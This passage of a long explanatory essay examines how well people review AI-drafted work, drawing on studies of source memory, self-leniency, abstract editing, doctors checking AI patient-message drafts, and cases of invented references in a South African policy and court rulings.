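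This second model also shows that memory for the source of ideas is poor overall, but it averages over all four combinations, so it doesn't confirm the especially steep loss in mixed work. It also failed to reproduce how answers varied together across items, so its percentages are rough. The evidence for the steeper loss in mixed work comes from the table, where the estimated differences are large.

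Forty short ideas from a single session are easier to mix up than the parts of one important plan, and the manager is unlikely to forget that an AI drafted the plan. But a twelve-week plan may contain dozens of steps, and after several rounds of rewording and a month of meetings, the manager may no longer know which ones came from the chatbot.

### False ownership

AI drafting can therefore produce false ownership as well as lost ownership. People who have just received an AI's text usually feel that it isn't theirs, but a week later they may believe that some of its ideas were their own. This differs from the ghostwriter effect, in which people know that the text they sign came from an AI. The same mistake also happens without AI. Zindulka and colleagues cite older experiments in which people unknowingly claimed other people's ideas after brainstorming together.

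The mistake matters because people assume they had reasons for their own ideas. Suppose an AI drafted a plan that put the transfer before the training, and the manager only reworded it. If a colleague asks why the transfer comes first, the manager may remember choosing that order and defend it, perhaps with a good argument thought up on the spot, even though nobody in the organisation ever weighed the alternative. Participants in the memory experiment never had to defend an idea, so how often this happens is unknown.

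False ownership also makes it harder to learn from a failure. Zindulka and colleagues note that people who misremember an AI's mistake as their own may lose faith in their expertise. They may also trust a document too much because they think they wrote it. If an organisation asks months later which parts of a plan came from an AI, as some courts and journals now ask about texts, it will get confident answers that are partly wrong.

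Light editing may carry the greatest risk, because putting an AI's plan in one's own words removes the clues to its origin without requiring anyone to reconsider its steps. People who retyped an AI's goals unchanged still felt little ownership of them two weeks later. That fits the last row of the table, where people remembered fairly well that both their ideas and their sentences had come from the AI. A manager who says in week seven that the plan is theirs may have reworded it and forgotten where it came from, rather than thought it through.

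## Whether people check their own work less strictly than an AI's

People tend to go easy on their own work, so feeling less ownership of a plan might do some good. If an AI's plan feels like somebody else's, its reader might judge it as they would a stranger's work and catch faults that an author would excuse. A manager who rewords the plan and comes to think of it as their own may feel too much ownership, and end up defending steps that nobody chose for a reason.

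This argument holds only if people are more lenient with their own work than with other people's, and treat an AI's draft as they would another person's. There is fairly good evidence that people are more lenient with their own work, but much less evidence that this leniency disappears when an AI writes the draft.

### Judging one's own argument as a stranger's

The best evidence that people are lenient with their own work comes from an experiment that tricked its participants. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) asked 237 people to solve five short logic puzzles, each with five possible answers, and explain their choices. Immediately afterwards, participants saw each puzzle again, with a reminder of their own answer and another participant's answer and explanation, and could change their minds.

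On the fourth puzzle, the researchers falsely reminded each person of an answer they had not given, and presented the person's real answer and explanation as a stranger's. People who had answered wrongly read that they had chosen the right answer, and those who had answered correctly read that they had chosen the most common wrong one. Anyone who accepted the "stranger's" argument was therefore agreeing with what they had written a few minutes earlier.

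More than half of the people who missed the swap refused to. A second experiment, with 174 people, gave almost the same result:

| Own argument, presented as a stranger's | Rejected, first experiment | Rejected, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| All arguments | 56% | 58% |
| Arguments for a wrong answer | 66% | 69% |
| Arguments for the right answer | 41% | 43% |

The last two rows differ by about 25 points in both experiments. This difference matters more than the overall rate because someone who rejected strangers' arguments only out of contrariness would reject good and bad ones equally often.

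The second experiment also measured how critical people were of their own answers while arguing for them. Participants first gave a quick, intuitive answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change it. Among those who later missed the swap, 20% changed a wrong answer to that puzzle at this stage and 24% changed a right one. Writing the argument did not help them tell their good answers from their bad ones, though they could partly do so when they thought the argument was someone else's. Trouche and colleagues suggest that this laziness makes sense in conversation, where a weak opening argument does little harm because the other person will object to it.

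### Doubts about the experiment

These figures leave out about half of the participants. When the researchers described the swap at the end, 53% of people in the first experiment and 46% in the second said they had noticed it. Trouche and colleagues excluded them, which left 108 and 86 people. This probably removed more people than necessary, since only 32% of those excluded from the first experiment could say which puzzle had been swapped. The exclusion also wasn't neutral, because people who had solved the puzzle correctly were more likely to say they had noticed (64% against 41% in the first experiment). The remaining people with a right answer may therefore have included more lucky guessers, who would give it up easily. The experiment can't measure how strictly the people who knew their own arguments best would judge them.

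Another difficulty is that people who rejected the argument also kept an answer they believed was theirs. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* (2018), by the same team, tested how strongly people favour answers they believe are their own. People estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw another person's estimates and could revise their own. For one or two countries, the researchers again swapped the labels. In all four experiments, people who missed the swap leaned towards the figure they believed was their own, even though their real estimate was the one presented as the other person's.

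So some of the 56% may have been loyal to the answer credited to them rather than critical of the argument. Loyalty also explains most of another apparent success in the first puzzle experiment, where the share of right answers among people who missed the swap rose from 41% to 62%. The swap had credited the right answer to everyone who had been wrong, so if they had all kept the answers credited to them, 59% would have been right. But loyalty alone can't explain why people rejected bad arguments more often than good ones, and the case for detachment depends on that result.

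Even that result may be partly due to the rival answer. People whose own answer was wrong were shown the right one as if it were theirs, and some may have seen that it was better without finding any flaw in the argument against it. Trouche and colleagues point out that people's answers did not improve when they looked at the puzzles again to write their arguments, so repetition isn't the explanation. But at that stage nobody had pointed them to a particular alternative. The experiment also had no group that knowingly reread its own arguments, so people may have been stricter partly because they were reviewing rather than writing, and not only because they thought the work was a stranger's. A manager who reread their own plan the next morning might be stricter too.

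A manager who asks a chatbot for a plan usually gets one plan and has nothing to compare it with. The 2018 article cites work by Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, who found that people discounted others' opinions much less when they had not first formed their own. Someone who never sketched the supplier change isn't protecting a view of their own, but they also have none that the AI's plan could contradict.

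### Backing a choice that is failing

A well-known example of people going easy on their own decisions comes from business research. In 1976, the organisational psychologist Barry Staw asked 240 students to play a financial officer at an imaginary company. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) describes how some students chose which of two divisions should receive $10 million, while others learned that a different officer had chosen. Everyone then saw five years of results and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students put the most money into the earlier choice when they had made it themselves and it had turned out badly, a pattern researchers call escalation of commitment.

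Later attempts to reproduce the result have had mixed success. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek and colleagues, 2021) found no sign of the effect among 365 people, who put more money into the more promising projects. FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in a register of replications, lists that failure and one mixed result from 2022. *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021), which used the methods of experimental economics, found that people reacted differently to bad news when it meant a financial loss and they had made the investment themselves.

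Dhanda and colleagues followed Staw's procedure closely with 400 people:

| Average given to the division chosen earlier, out of $20 million | It had done well | It had done badly |
|---|---|---|
| The participant had chosen it | $11.49 million | $8.41 million |
| Another officer had chosen it | $9.02 million | $6.99 million |

People who had made the first choice gave that division more money (d = 0.41), as in Staw's 1976 study. But they gave it more after success than after failure, the reverse of Staw's result, and choosing had no significantly greater effect when the division was failing. Even those who had picked the failing division gave it less than half of the new money. On this evidence, people who chose a plan respond to bad news about it, but they start from a more favourable view. A manager might therefore cut back a troubled plan a little less than a newcomer would, which is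 a much milder failing than putting a lot more money into it.

The favourable view may come from preferring a project rather than from having chosen it. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, point out that people who choose a project usually prefer it, whereas people who inherit one include both supporters and doubters. In their two experiments, people who had inherited a failing project but preferred it reinvested about as much as those who had chosen it. Once the researchers accounted for preference, responsibility for the choice made no further difference.

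Trouche and colleagues say much the same about arguments. They cite earlier research in which people examined other people's arguments only superficially when they agreed with the conclusion. They argue that people are lenient with their own arguments mainly for the same reason, since they always agree with their own conclusions.

This is a serious problem for the idea that AI drafting makes people stricter, because it means that readers are stricter only if they dislike or doubt the plan, not merely because they didn't write it. People in the goals experiment did care less about the goals an AI gave them. But a manager who asks for a plan to change suppliers has already decided to change, and was hoping for a tidy schedule that finishes before the old contract ends. They may be as lenient with that plan as if they had written it.

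Organisations have tried to avoid the problem by giving the later decision to someone who didn't make the first one. Barton, Duchon and Dunegan tested this in a working organisation, because most earlier research had used students, and found conditional support for it. A manager reviewing an AI-drafted plan is less independent than a new decision-maker would be, because the manager wanted the plan, chose its aim and wrote the request, even though the AI drafted it.

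### A trial with research abstracts

Testing whether people are stricter with AI drafts requires giving them drafts from different sources and observing what they do. Hazra, Majumder and colleagues (2026) did this in *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, using abstracts, the short summaries at the start of research papers. They took 45 computer science papers published in 2024 and had GPT-4o write a new abstract for each from extracts of the paper. They then recruited 297 people with a background in computer science to act as "authors". Each edited three abstracts with the extracts alongside, producing 891 edited abstracts in total.

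The researchers randomly assigned each author to receive either the published abstracts or the AI's, and also randomized whether to disclose the source. Three reviewers, who did not know the source, compared each edited version with the published abstract and decided by majority vote whether to accept it. Authors earned $15 for taking part and another $15 if one of their abstracts, picked at random, was accepted, so they had a reason to edit well.

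The researchers measured editing as the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that would turn the original into the edited version.

| Who wrote the draft | Source disclosed to the author | Average characters changed | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | No | 310 | 73.0% |
| A person | Yes | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI | No | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI | Yes | 211 | 77.3% |

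Authors who didn't know the source of the abstracts changed about 65 fewer characters in the AI's than in the human ones. They also rated the AI's abstracts more readable, at an average of 73 out of 100 compared with 68, and the more readable they found an abstract, the less they edited it. How much they trusted or used AI made little difference at this stage, which is unsurprising because nobody had told them an AI was involved.

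Disclosure reduced average edits to the human abstracts from 310 characters to 248. Edits to the AI's abstracts also fell, from 245 characters to 211, though chance could explain a drop of that size. If people were stricter with machines than with other people, disclosure should have led them to edit the AI's abstracts more. The gap between human and AI drafts narrowed mainly because people edited the human text less, and the remaining difference was no longer significant. Hazra and colleagues suspect that people hold back from rewriting text once they know that another person wrote it.

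Attitudes to AI did matter once authors knew the source. Those who said they would use AI for such work themselves edited the AI's abstracts markedly less when they knew an AI had written them, while disclosure made little difference to the others. People who ask an AI for plans in an office are by definition willing to use it, like the first group.

Authors with doctorates were the exception. When they didn't know the source, they edited the AI's abstracts more than the human ones, while authors with bachelor's or master's degrees did the opposite. Hazra and colleagues think that experienced writers recognise the quirks of AI prose, while less experienced ones mistake its smoothness for quality. This is plausible, but it rests on one of several subgroups they compared, so the result needs replicating.

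The acceptance rates slightly support the argument for strictness. Reviewers accepted 77.3% of the edited AI abstracts when authors knew the source and 70.6% when they didn't, though the difference falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.081). Hazra and colleagues link the rise to editing, because abstracts with more edits were generally more likely to be accepted. But authors who knew the source changed less on average, which doesn't fit that explanation well. If the rise is real, it probably came from better-chosen edits.

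The trial has two larger limits as a test of whether people are stricter with an AI's work than with their own. First, nobody edited their own text, so the trial only compares how people treat an AI's work and another person's. Second, the amount someone edits a text doesn't show whether they found its faults. An author can change 300 characters to improve a paragraph's rhythm and leave a false claim in the middle of it. The manager could have repaired the twelve-week plan by adding the 21 characters "Week 6: test transfer" and moving the later dates.

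People who judge a text more harshly haven't necessarily checked it better, either. Hazra and colleagues cite experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators read identical passages from German theses with different labels. The evaluators preferred passages with a human author's name, even when the label was false. Because the text was the same, the AI label can't have helped them find a real difference in quality. It only lowered their ratings, much as the AI label on the water-drinking slogans led people to rate them as less creative.

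### What a strict reader needs

Detachment improves checking only if the reader sees the draft as someone else's, has some reason to doubt it, and knows enough to judge it. The puzzle experiment met all three conditions by design, but everyday work with an AI often doesn't.

People can most easily see the draft as someone else's in the first few minutes. After that, they can start to mistake the AI's ideas for their own (source confusion), especially if they have reworded them. A long prompt may have a similar effect from the start, because people feel more ownership of a text when they have told the AI what to include. A manager who lists the main steps and gets them back in a table is partly reading their own plan, and will probably be as lenient with those steps as any author would be.

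The puzzles gave participants a reason to doubt the "stranger", who always disagreed with the answer they believed they had given. An AI that drafts a plan on request rarely contradicts the person who asked. Trouche and colleagues argue in the 2018 article that people are wary of what others tell them because others have their own interests, and that they relax when a source seems honest and competent. If the new software supplier had written the twelve-week plan, the manager would have wondered whether its dates suited the supplier. A chatbot has no obvious stake in the schedule, so a manager who trusts it may be less wary, although it can leave out a test period as easily as a supplier can. None of these experiments tested whether people are less wary of an AI for this reason.

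Reviewing an AI-drafted plan differs most clearly from the puzzle task in how much the reviewer knows. The puzzle participants judged their own arguments with a stranger's detachment, but they still had the knowledge gained from working on the puzzle minutes before. Someone who receives an AI-drafted plan did not do the work, so they have the detachment without the knowledge. In the programming experiment where researchers secretly altered working code, people found the most faults in programs they had written themselves, though remembering the original helped them.

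A puzzle contains everything needed to solve it, so a careful reader can find the error from the text alone. But a reader can see that the supplier plan needs a test before the old contract ends only if they know something about data transfers that the plan doesn't mention. Fluent text makes it harder for readers to notice that they lack this knowledge. They can still judge whether the plan reads well, and the abstracts trial suggests that many people take good writing as a sign that little needs changing.

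### The same flawed plan under three names

None of these studies gave people the same flawed plan and varied only whose work they believed it was, but such an experiment would be feasible. Managers could plan several small projects by choosing and ordering steps from a fixed list, so that many of them would produce nearly the same plans. Two weeks later, they would review a set of plans, all worded uniformly to hide who wrote them. Researchers would have removed a necessary step from half of the plans, and would tell each manager, at random, that a given plan was the manager's own, a colleague's or an AI's.

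The managers would approve or reject each plan and describe any fault they found. Their score would be the share of flawed plans they reject minus the share of sound plans they reject, so rejecting plans at random would score zero on average. Their descriptions would separate people who found the missing step from people who just had a bad feeling about the plan. The researchers should keep everyone in the main analysis, including those who suspect that a label is false, to avoid the gap that the exclusions left in the puzzle experiment.

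If detachment helps, managers should score higher on plans they attribute to a colleague or an AI than on plans they think are their own. If trust in the AI cancels that benefit, they should score higher only on the colleague's plans. If an AI label just makes them harsher, they will reject more of the AI's plans, both sound and flawed, and score no better.

The labels would test only the effect of believing that an AI wrote the plan. AI drafting also removes the work of planning, so the experiment would need another group of managers who had not planned the projects and were told that an AI had written the plans. An employer deciding whether to let AI write the first draft would want to compare that group with managers who had planned the projects themselves and knew that the plans were their own.

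## How often reviewers miss errors in AI drafts

A reviewer who is willing to criticise a plan still has to find what is wrong with it. They have to read the draft, work out what a good plan would need, compare the two, notice what is missing, and then change or reject the draft. Starting from an AI's draft can make each of these steps harder.

The manager's twelve-week plan read well, so nothing in it made them stop and reread. To judge it, they needed their own idea of what a change of supplier involves. But it was easy to use the draft's own stages as the standard, and almost any plan looks complete when judged by its own outline. The missing test period was harder to notice than a wrong date on the page would have been, because the manager had to think of it unprompted. Even if the schedule had seemed tight, they would have had to decide that a vague doubt was worth reopening a finished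 document.

When researchers know where the errors are, they can measure how often reviewers miss them. It is much harder to tell at which step a reviewer went wrong.

### Plans that looked fine

In the experiment closest to the manager's situation, people reviewed plans that an AI agent was about to carry out. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks in a simulated environment and an agent built on GPT-3.5, now an old model. For each task, the agent wrote a plan in numbered steps and then carried it out one step at a time.

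About half of the participants could edit the plan before the agent started, by rewording, adding, deleting or splitting steps. The rest could see the plan but not change it. In each group, some people watched the agent work alone, while others could correct its actions as it worked. Three of the six tasks had a flawed plan.

| Task | AI's plan | Correct results when people could not edit the plan | Correct results when they could |
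|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 0% | 10–13% |
| Paying a credit card bill | Flawed | 72–78% | 66–75% |
| Booking a television repair | Flawed | 42–44% | 36–52% |
| Setting and changing alarms | Sound | 89–95% | 75–82% |
| Booking return flights | Sound | 91–98% | 90–92% |
| Planning a trip to Japan | Sound | 6–23% | 3–22% |

The ends of each range are the figures for the group that let the agent work alone and the group that could correct its actions. Editing the plan had a statistically significant effect in only two tasks, helping in one and hurting in the other.

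Being able to edit the plan helped participants with the currency exchanges. The AI had put both exchanges into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always skipped one. Although a tutorial had explained this rule and a button let participants split the step, only about one in nine of those who could edit the plan ended up with a correct result.

The plan for the alarm task was already correct, and editing lowered the success rate from about 92% to 78%. Editing also lowered the researchers' quality ratings for the other two sound plans. Participants used the delete button 394 times and the add button 183 times, and some complained that the plans were too detailed. They may have removed details that the agent needed. The harm from editing might be slightly greater than reported, because He and colleagues excluded four people who had produced more than three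 bad plans out of six.

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to lead to a correct outcome. Among those who could not edit the plans, 3% to 21% distrusted the flawed plans and 3% to 19% distrusted the sound ones, depending on the plan and the group. The average was about 13% for both, so people were no more suspicious of the flawed plans. Rejecting the plans they distrusted would have worked no better than rejecting one plan in eight at random.

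That comparison is a little unfair to the participants. Trusting the flawed credit card plan was reasonable because it usually led to the right result anyway. The sound trip plan usually failed because the agent chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. The currency plan is a clearer test because it failed every time unless someone edited it. Between 80% and 89% of the people who could not edit it trusted it. One participant wrote that they "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

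People did better at catching a mistake once they could see its result. In the trip task, correcting the agent's actions raised the success rate from about 5% to 22%. People could compare the agent's specific itinerary with the list of places in the request, which gave them a standard that didn't come from the AI. Most still missed the mismatch. The manager had no such list, and saw the result of the missing step only in week seven.

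The participants came from an online panel and earned a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result, a weak incentive to read carefully. They also had to learn the rules of an unfamiliar system in a few minutes. Someone reviewing a plan in their own field should do better.

### Faulty drafts in a doctor's inbox

Doctors reviewing replies to patients have the expertise the panel lacked. Many American hospitals let patients send their doctors written questions, and some now have an AI draft the replies. In 2025, Biro and colleagues published a simulation in which 20 practising primary-care doctors each reviewed and edited 18 AI drafts. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the serious errors in four of them. One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third overlooked urgent signs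 of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI drafts, four of which contained errors. On average, the doctors missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and, depending on the draft, 35% to 45% sent it without any edits.

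These figures also show that a hospital couldn't rely on edits as a sign of careful review. For each faulty draft, at least 65% of the doctors missed the error and at most 45% sent the draft untouched, so at least 20% (four or more doctors) changed something in the draft but left the error in place.

In the simulation, only five of the 20 doctors caught the child's diabetic emergency, which the draft didn't mention. But no more than seven caught any one of the four errors, including the misspelled medicine, which was visible on the screen. A difference of two doctors in a sample this small doesn't show that omissions are especially hard to spot. Perhaps many of the doctors were not reading closely.

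Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less vigilant because most drafts contained no error. In the survey afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use. Errors are probably rarer in everyday use than the study's four in 18 drafts, which would give doctors even less reason to stay alert. But doctors also have more reason to be careful with real patients than with simulated ones.

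We can't tell from the simulation how much of this failure the AI caused, because nobody answered the same messages without a draft. A tired doctor might have missed the blood clot anyway, although they probably wouldn't have copied someone else's misspelling. For a fair comparison, researchers could have some doctors start from the faulty draft and others write their own reply, then count how many in each group send a message telling the child's parents to go to hospital at once.

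Most of the studies don't compare AI drafts with people's own work. He and colleagues had no group that planned the tasks alone, and nobody in the trial with research abstracts edited their own text. The programming experiment with secretly altered code did include self-written work, but its faults were added after the drafts were written. So the studies show that reviewers miss many errors in AI drafts, but not whether the same people would have made fewer errors working alone.

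### Whose answer the doctor sends

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) compared replies that doctors wrote themselves with AI drafts that they edited. In 2023, six cancer specialists at a Boston hospital answered invented patient messages as they normally would, then edited GPT-4 drafts until they were clinically acceptable to send. Each doctor handled 26 messages both ways.

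The handwritten replies averaged 34 words, the AI's drafts 169, and the drafts the doctors had edited 160. Two other doctors sorted the content of all the replies into ten categories. The content of the edited replies differed sharply from that of the handwritten ones, but not significantly from that of the unedited drafts.

Compared with the replies doctors wrote themselves, the AI's drafts contained more patient education, more advice on self-care and more about what to do if things got worse. They were less likely to tell the patient to come in or to say what the doctor would do next. Even after doctors edited the drafts, the messages they sent had a different balance of content from their own replies. Chen and colleagues conclude that doctors might be adopting the AI's assessment and not just its phrasing.

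Another explanation is that the doctors were following their instructions, which asked them to make each draft acceptable, a lower bar than making it match what they would have written. A busy doctor who writes 34 words may be glad to send a longer explanation that is already written. *Harvard Medical School's Responding to patient messages using LLMs*, a summary of the study, reports that 58% of the drafts were safe and usable without edits, so leaving the text alone was often the right decision.

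The change in emphasis still matters because the AI was weakest on the same kind of content that its drafts tended to leave out. The doctors judged that 7.1% of the drafts could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and that one in 156 could lead to a death. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was or what the patient should do about it. The published results do not include the most useful figure, which is how many of the dangerous drafts the doctors corrected.

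The drafts also increased the doctors' agreement on clinical content, from a kappa of 0.10 to 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Patients may benefit if the advice they get depends less on which doctor answers. But doctors who start from the same draft can also agree on its mistakes. Likewise, if two managers review the same AI-drafted plan, their agreement is weaker evidence that the plan is sound than if each had first sketched a plan alone.

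### Questions that a draft leaves out

In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues at Dartmouth (2026) measured what AI-drafted replies to patients tend to omit. They drew on 146,000 exchanges between patients and clinicians at a large rural health system, sorted the content of replies into themes such as reassurance, questions and treatment plans, and compared what clinicians wrote with what several AI models drafted.

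| Share of replies that contained | Clinicians | AI models without special instructions |
|---|---|---|
| A question about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| A question about medicines | 30% | 5% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% |

The models gave assessments and advice in cases where a clinician would often have asked for more information first. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman who took medicine for acid reflux and had constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while the doctor asked whether she could be pregnant.

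This is the same kind of gap as the missing test period. A draft that offers diet advice looks complete, and a reviewer who checks the advice may find nothing wrong with it. To see the problem, they have to set the draft aside and think about what else could cause nausea in a woman of that age. Planning tools could fail similarly if they produce a schedule without first asking when the old contract ends or whether anyone has tested the new system.

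Better instructions can close some of the gap. When the researchers listed the themes of a good reply in the prompt, the share of drafts that included a question about symptoms rose from 2% to 26%. The figures in the table are averages for three small models, and larger models may need less prompting.

The Dartmouth analysis also estimated how much editing the drafts would need. Another AI model compared each draft, sentence by sentence, with a reply a clinician had written, and counted the sentences the clinician could keep, would have to delete and would have to add. By this measure, the best models would save a clinician only 25% to 26% of the edits.

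Using one clinician's reply as a draft for another would save 24%, almost exactly as much as using the AI's draft. Clinicians differ so much in what they write that two good replies to the same message have little in common, so an AI's draft can differ greatly from a doctor's reply without being worse.

Nobody in this analysis edited a draft. The estimate assumes that clinicians would edit each draft into the reply they would have written, but the cancer specialists in Boston kept most of what the AI gave them. The Dartmouth researchers warn that doctors may spend longer correcting drafts than they would writing replies themselves. This is possible, but the researchers timed no one. In practice, reviewers are at least as likely to accept a draft that differs from their own idea because they see nothing definitely wrong with it.

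### Drafts that clinicians don't use

Evidence from real hospitals seems more reassuring, at least at first. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers 23 studies, some of which followed AI drafting tools in daily use. In one early deployment, 162 clinicians used an average of 20% of the drafts. Another hospital system reported 12%. In a third, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, but nurses had joined the doctors by then, so the doctors may not have changed their habits.

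Clinicians in that third deployment used 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing. In the simulation, by contrast, 35% to 45% of doctors sent a faulty draft unedited. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that clinicians in live pilots rarely used the drafts, and that nearly all drafts needed edits before they were sent.

One reason for the difference is that clinicians at work can ignore a draft and write their own reply, while the doctors in the simulation had to deal with every draft they received. People who can easily decline a draft probably keep mostly those close to what they wanted to say. On this evidence, it would be wrong to assume that professionals approve whatever an AI drafts.

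But a clinician who doesn't use a draft hasn't necessarily found an error in it. They may have disliked its tone, thought it too long or never read it. A low rate of use also doesn't show how well clinicians check the drafts they keep. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 replies and 70 of them would be dangerous if sent unedited, about the rate in the Boston study. If clinicians use a fifth of the drafts, chosen without regard to errors, they will start from 14 of the dangerous ones. If they then miss two-thirds of the errors, as the doctors in the simulation did, about nine dangerous replies will reach patients.

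This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines different doctors, messages and AI models. If clinicians discard bad drafts more often than good ones, far fewer than nine will get through. If they use more drafts, the number will rise. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* describes a hospital outside the English-speaking world where clinicians started from the AI's draft for 58% of messages. At that rate, the same calculation gives about 27.

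Among those clinicians, the ones who used more than a tenth of a draft kept about 86% of the AI's wording in the final message. They wrote faster than people who started from scratch, but took longer to begin replying, so they saved no time overall. Hu and colleagues report a similar result from an American trial, in which doctors with access to drafts spent more time reading and no less time replying. The extra reading time could reflect real checking, or just the time it takes to read a second, longer text.

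Low use may not last, because the drafts are getting better. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated replies to 51 messages without knowing which system had written each one. Drafts from the software company Epic, whose tool many American hospitals use, scored 2.95 out of 5. Drafts from a hospital-run system using newer models scored 4.27 and 4.39, and the clinicians thought these would need much less editing.

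Better drafts should contain fewer errors, and that may matter more to patients than anything a reviewer does. If a new model makes a tenth as many mistakes as the old one, patients would be safer even if reviewers missed all of them than they were when reviewers caught half of the old model's. But each remaining error will be harder to catch, because it will appear in a well-written reply from a system that has been right many times. Cao and colleagues measured how good the drafts seemed, and did not establish that they were clinically safe.

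### A national policy with invented references

Outside hospitals, the best-known failures involve references to books, articles or court cases that don't exist. Language models sometimes generate such references, an error called hallucination. In spring 2026, this happened in a government's plan for regulating AI.

On 25 March, South Africa's Cabinet approved a draft National Artificial Intelligence Policy for public comment, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). The government published the draft on 10 April and gave the public two months to respond. The news outlet News24 then discovered that several academic journals in its references were "completely fictitious", according to ITWeb's *SA's draft AI policy officially retracted* (2026). On 26 April, the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, confirmed that the reference list contained invented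 sources and withdrew the draft.

Cabinet approved the withdrawal in June, as SAnews' *Cabinet approves withdrawal of AI policy* (2026) reports, and a formal notice followed on 12 June. Whitehead's *South Africans Won’t See Redrafted AI Policy Before March 2027, Official Says* (2026) reports that the public won't see a new version before March 2027. A fault that anyone could have found with a search engine has delayed the policy by about a year.

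Malatsi's later explanation is the headline of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. Schutters (2026), in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*, reports that the minister also insisted that "we were very, very robust in the feedback to the department" from the first draft. Both statements can be true, because ministers and officials can argue hard about what a policy should do and never look up the articles it cites. They review the parts that interest them and assume the routine parts are in order.

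That assumption was fairly safe with human authors. An official might cite an article carelessly or out of context, but would rarely invent a journal, so reviewers learned that they could skip the bibliography without missing much. A language model makes different mistakes, and a reviewer who takes the same shortcuts will skip some of the places where they occur. The manager may have made a similar assumption. Experienced project planners hardly ever forget to test a transfer, so a reader used to their plans has no habit of looking for the test.

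The case is weaker evidence about AI-drafted plans than it first appears. The invented references show that somebody probably used an AI for part of the document, but not that an AI wrote the first full draft. Officials could have written the whole policy themselves and then asked a chatbot for supporting literature. In that case, the failure would be that nobody checked the references the AI supplied.

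Not every layer of review failed. Cabinet had approved the draft for public comment but hadn't adopted it as policy. Public comment lets outsiders find what the government has missed, and journalists found this problem within about two weeks. They hadn't helped write the policy, had a professional interest in finding errors, and could check the references without special knowledge, but few workplace plans get readers like that.

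### Court papers and other public cases

The South African policy is one of several such cases. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) lists five times AI errors embarrassed governments. Lawyers have also cited AI-invented judgments in court.

A South African case from July 2026 suggests that the problem has spread from the people who argue cases to the people who decide them. *AI hallucinations strike again at SA courts* (Moyo, 2026) reports that a Labour Court judge halted disciplinary proceedings against three employees of the Matjhabeng municipality until the court could review two rulings they had challenged. The judge found initial evidence that the chairperson of the hearing may have relied on invented legal authorities in key rulings, including those two. A year earlier, another South African judge had ordered an investigation of lawyers who cited non-existent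 cases.

If the suspicion about the chairperson is right, the person whose job was to weigh both sides accepted authorities that a few minutes in a legal database would have exposed. The chairperson had full formal power to reject the AI's text but seems not to have decided to check it. That would explain the failure without any theory about frames or missing standards.

Such cases prove that responsible people sometimes sign AI text without checking it, even when their reputation or somebody's job depends on it, but they can't show how often this happens. Turning a count of court cases into a rate would require knowing how many filings lawyers prepared with AI and how many of those contained invented citations that nobody noticed, and neither number is available. The count could rise because lawyers have become more careless, because more of them use AI with the same care as before, or because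 judges and opponents have learned to look for fake citations.

A random sample would give a better answer. Researchers could take several hundred filings from one court, look up every citation, and do the same for filings from before 2022. The older filings would show how often lawyers cited non-existent or wrong cases without AI, since people also miscopy references. This method would still measure only citation errors.

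Invented citations dominate the public record partly because they are easy to prove. Anyone can check whether a case exists, and in court the other side has a strong reason to do so. An AI draft that leaves out a lawyer's best argument harms the client just as much, but the opponent has no reason to point out the omission. The manager's plan contained no references, so nobody could have discovered its fault by looking something up.

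## Procedures that keep people thinking about the plan

Asking what happens if the transfer doesn't work the first time might have exposed the fault in the manager's plan. Telling reviewers that an AI wrote a plan probably isn't enough to make them ask such questions, since people didn't edit AI-written research abstracts more heavily when told that an AI had written them. Researchers have instead tried building such questions into the review, or having people do more of the writing themselves.

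### Making people pause before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes a person reason about an AI's output before going on. The idea comes from medicine, where a doctor might have to complete a checklist or rule out a second diagnosis before acting on the first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI-assisted decisions.

Researchers showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but for a quarter of the meals it failed to identify the ingredient that most needed replacing. In some designs, people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. In others, they had to click a button to see it, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice before seeing it and then decide whether to change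 that choice. Ghosh and colleagues later described this experiment as making people consider why the AI might be wrong, but none of the designs required them to do that.

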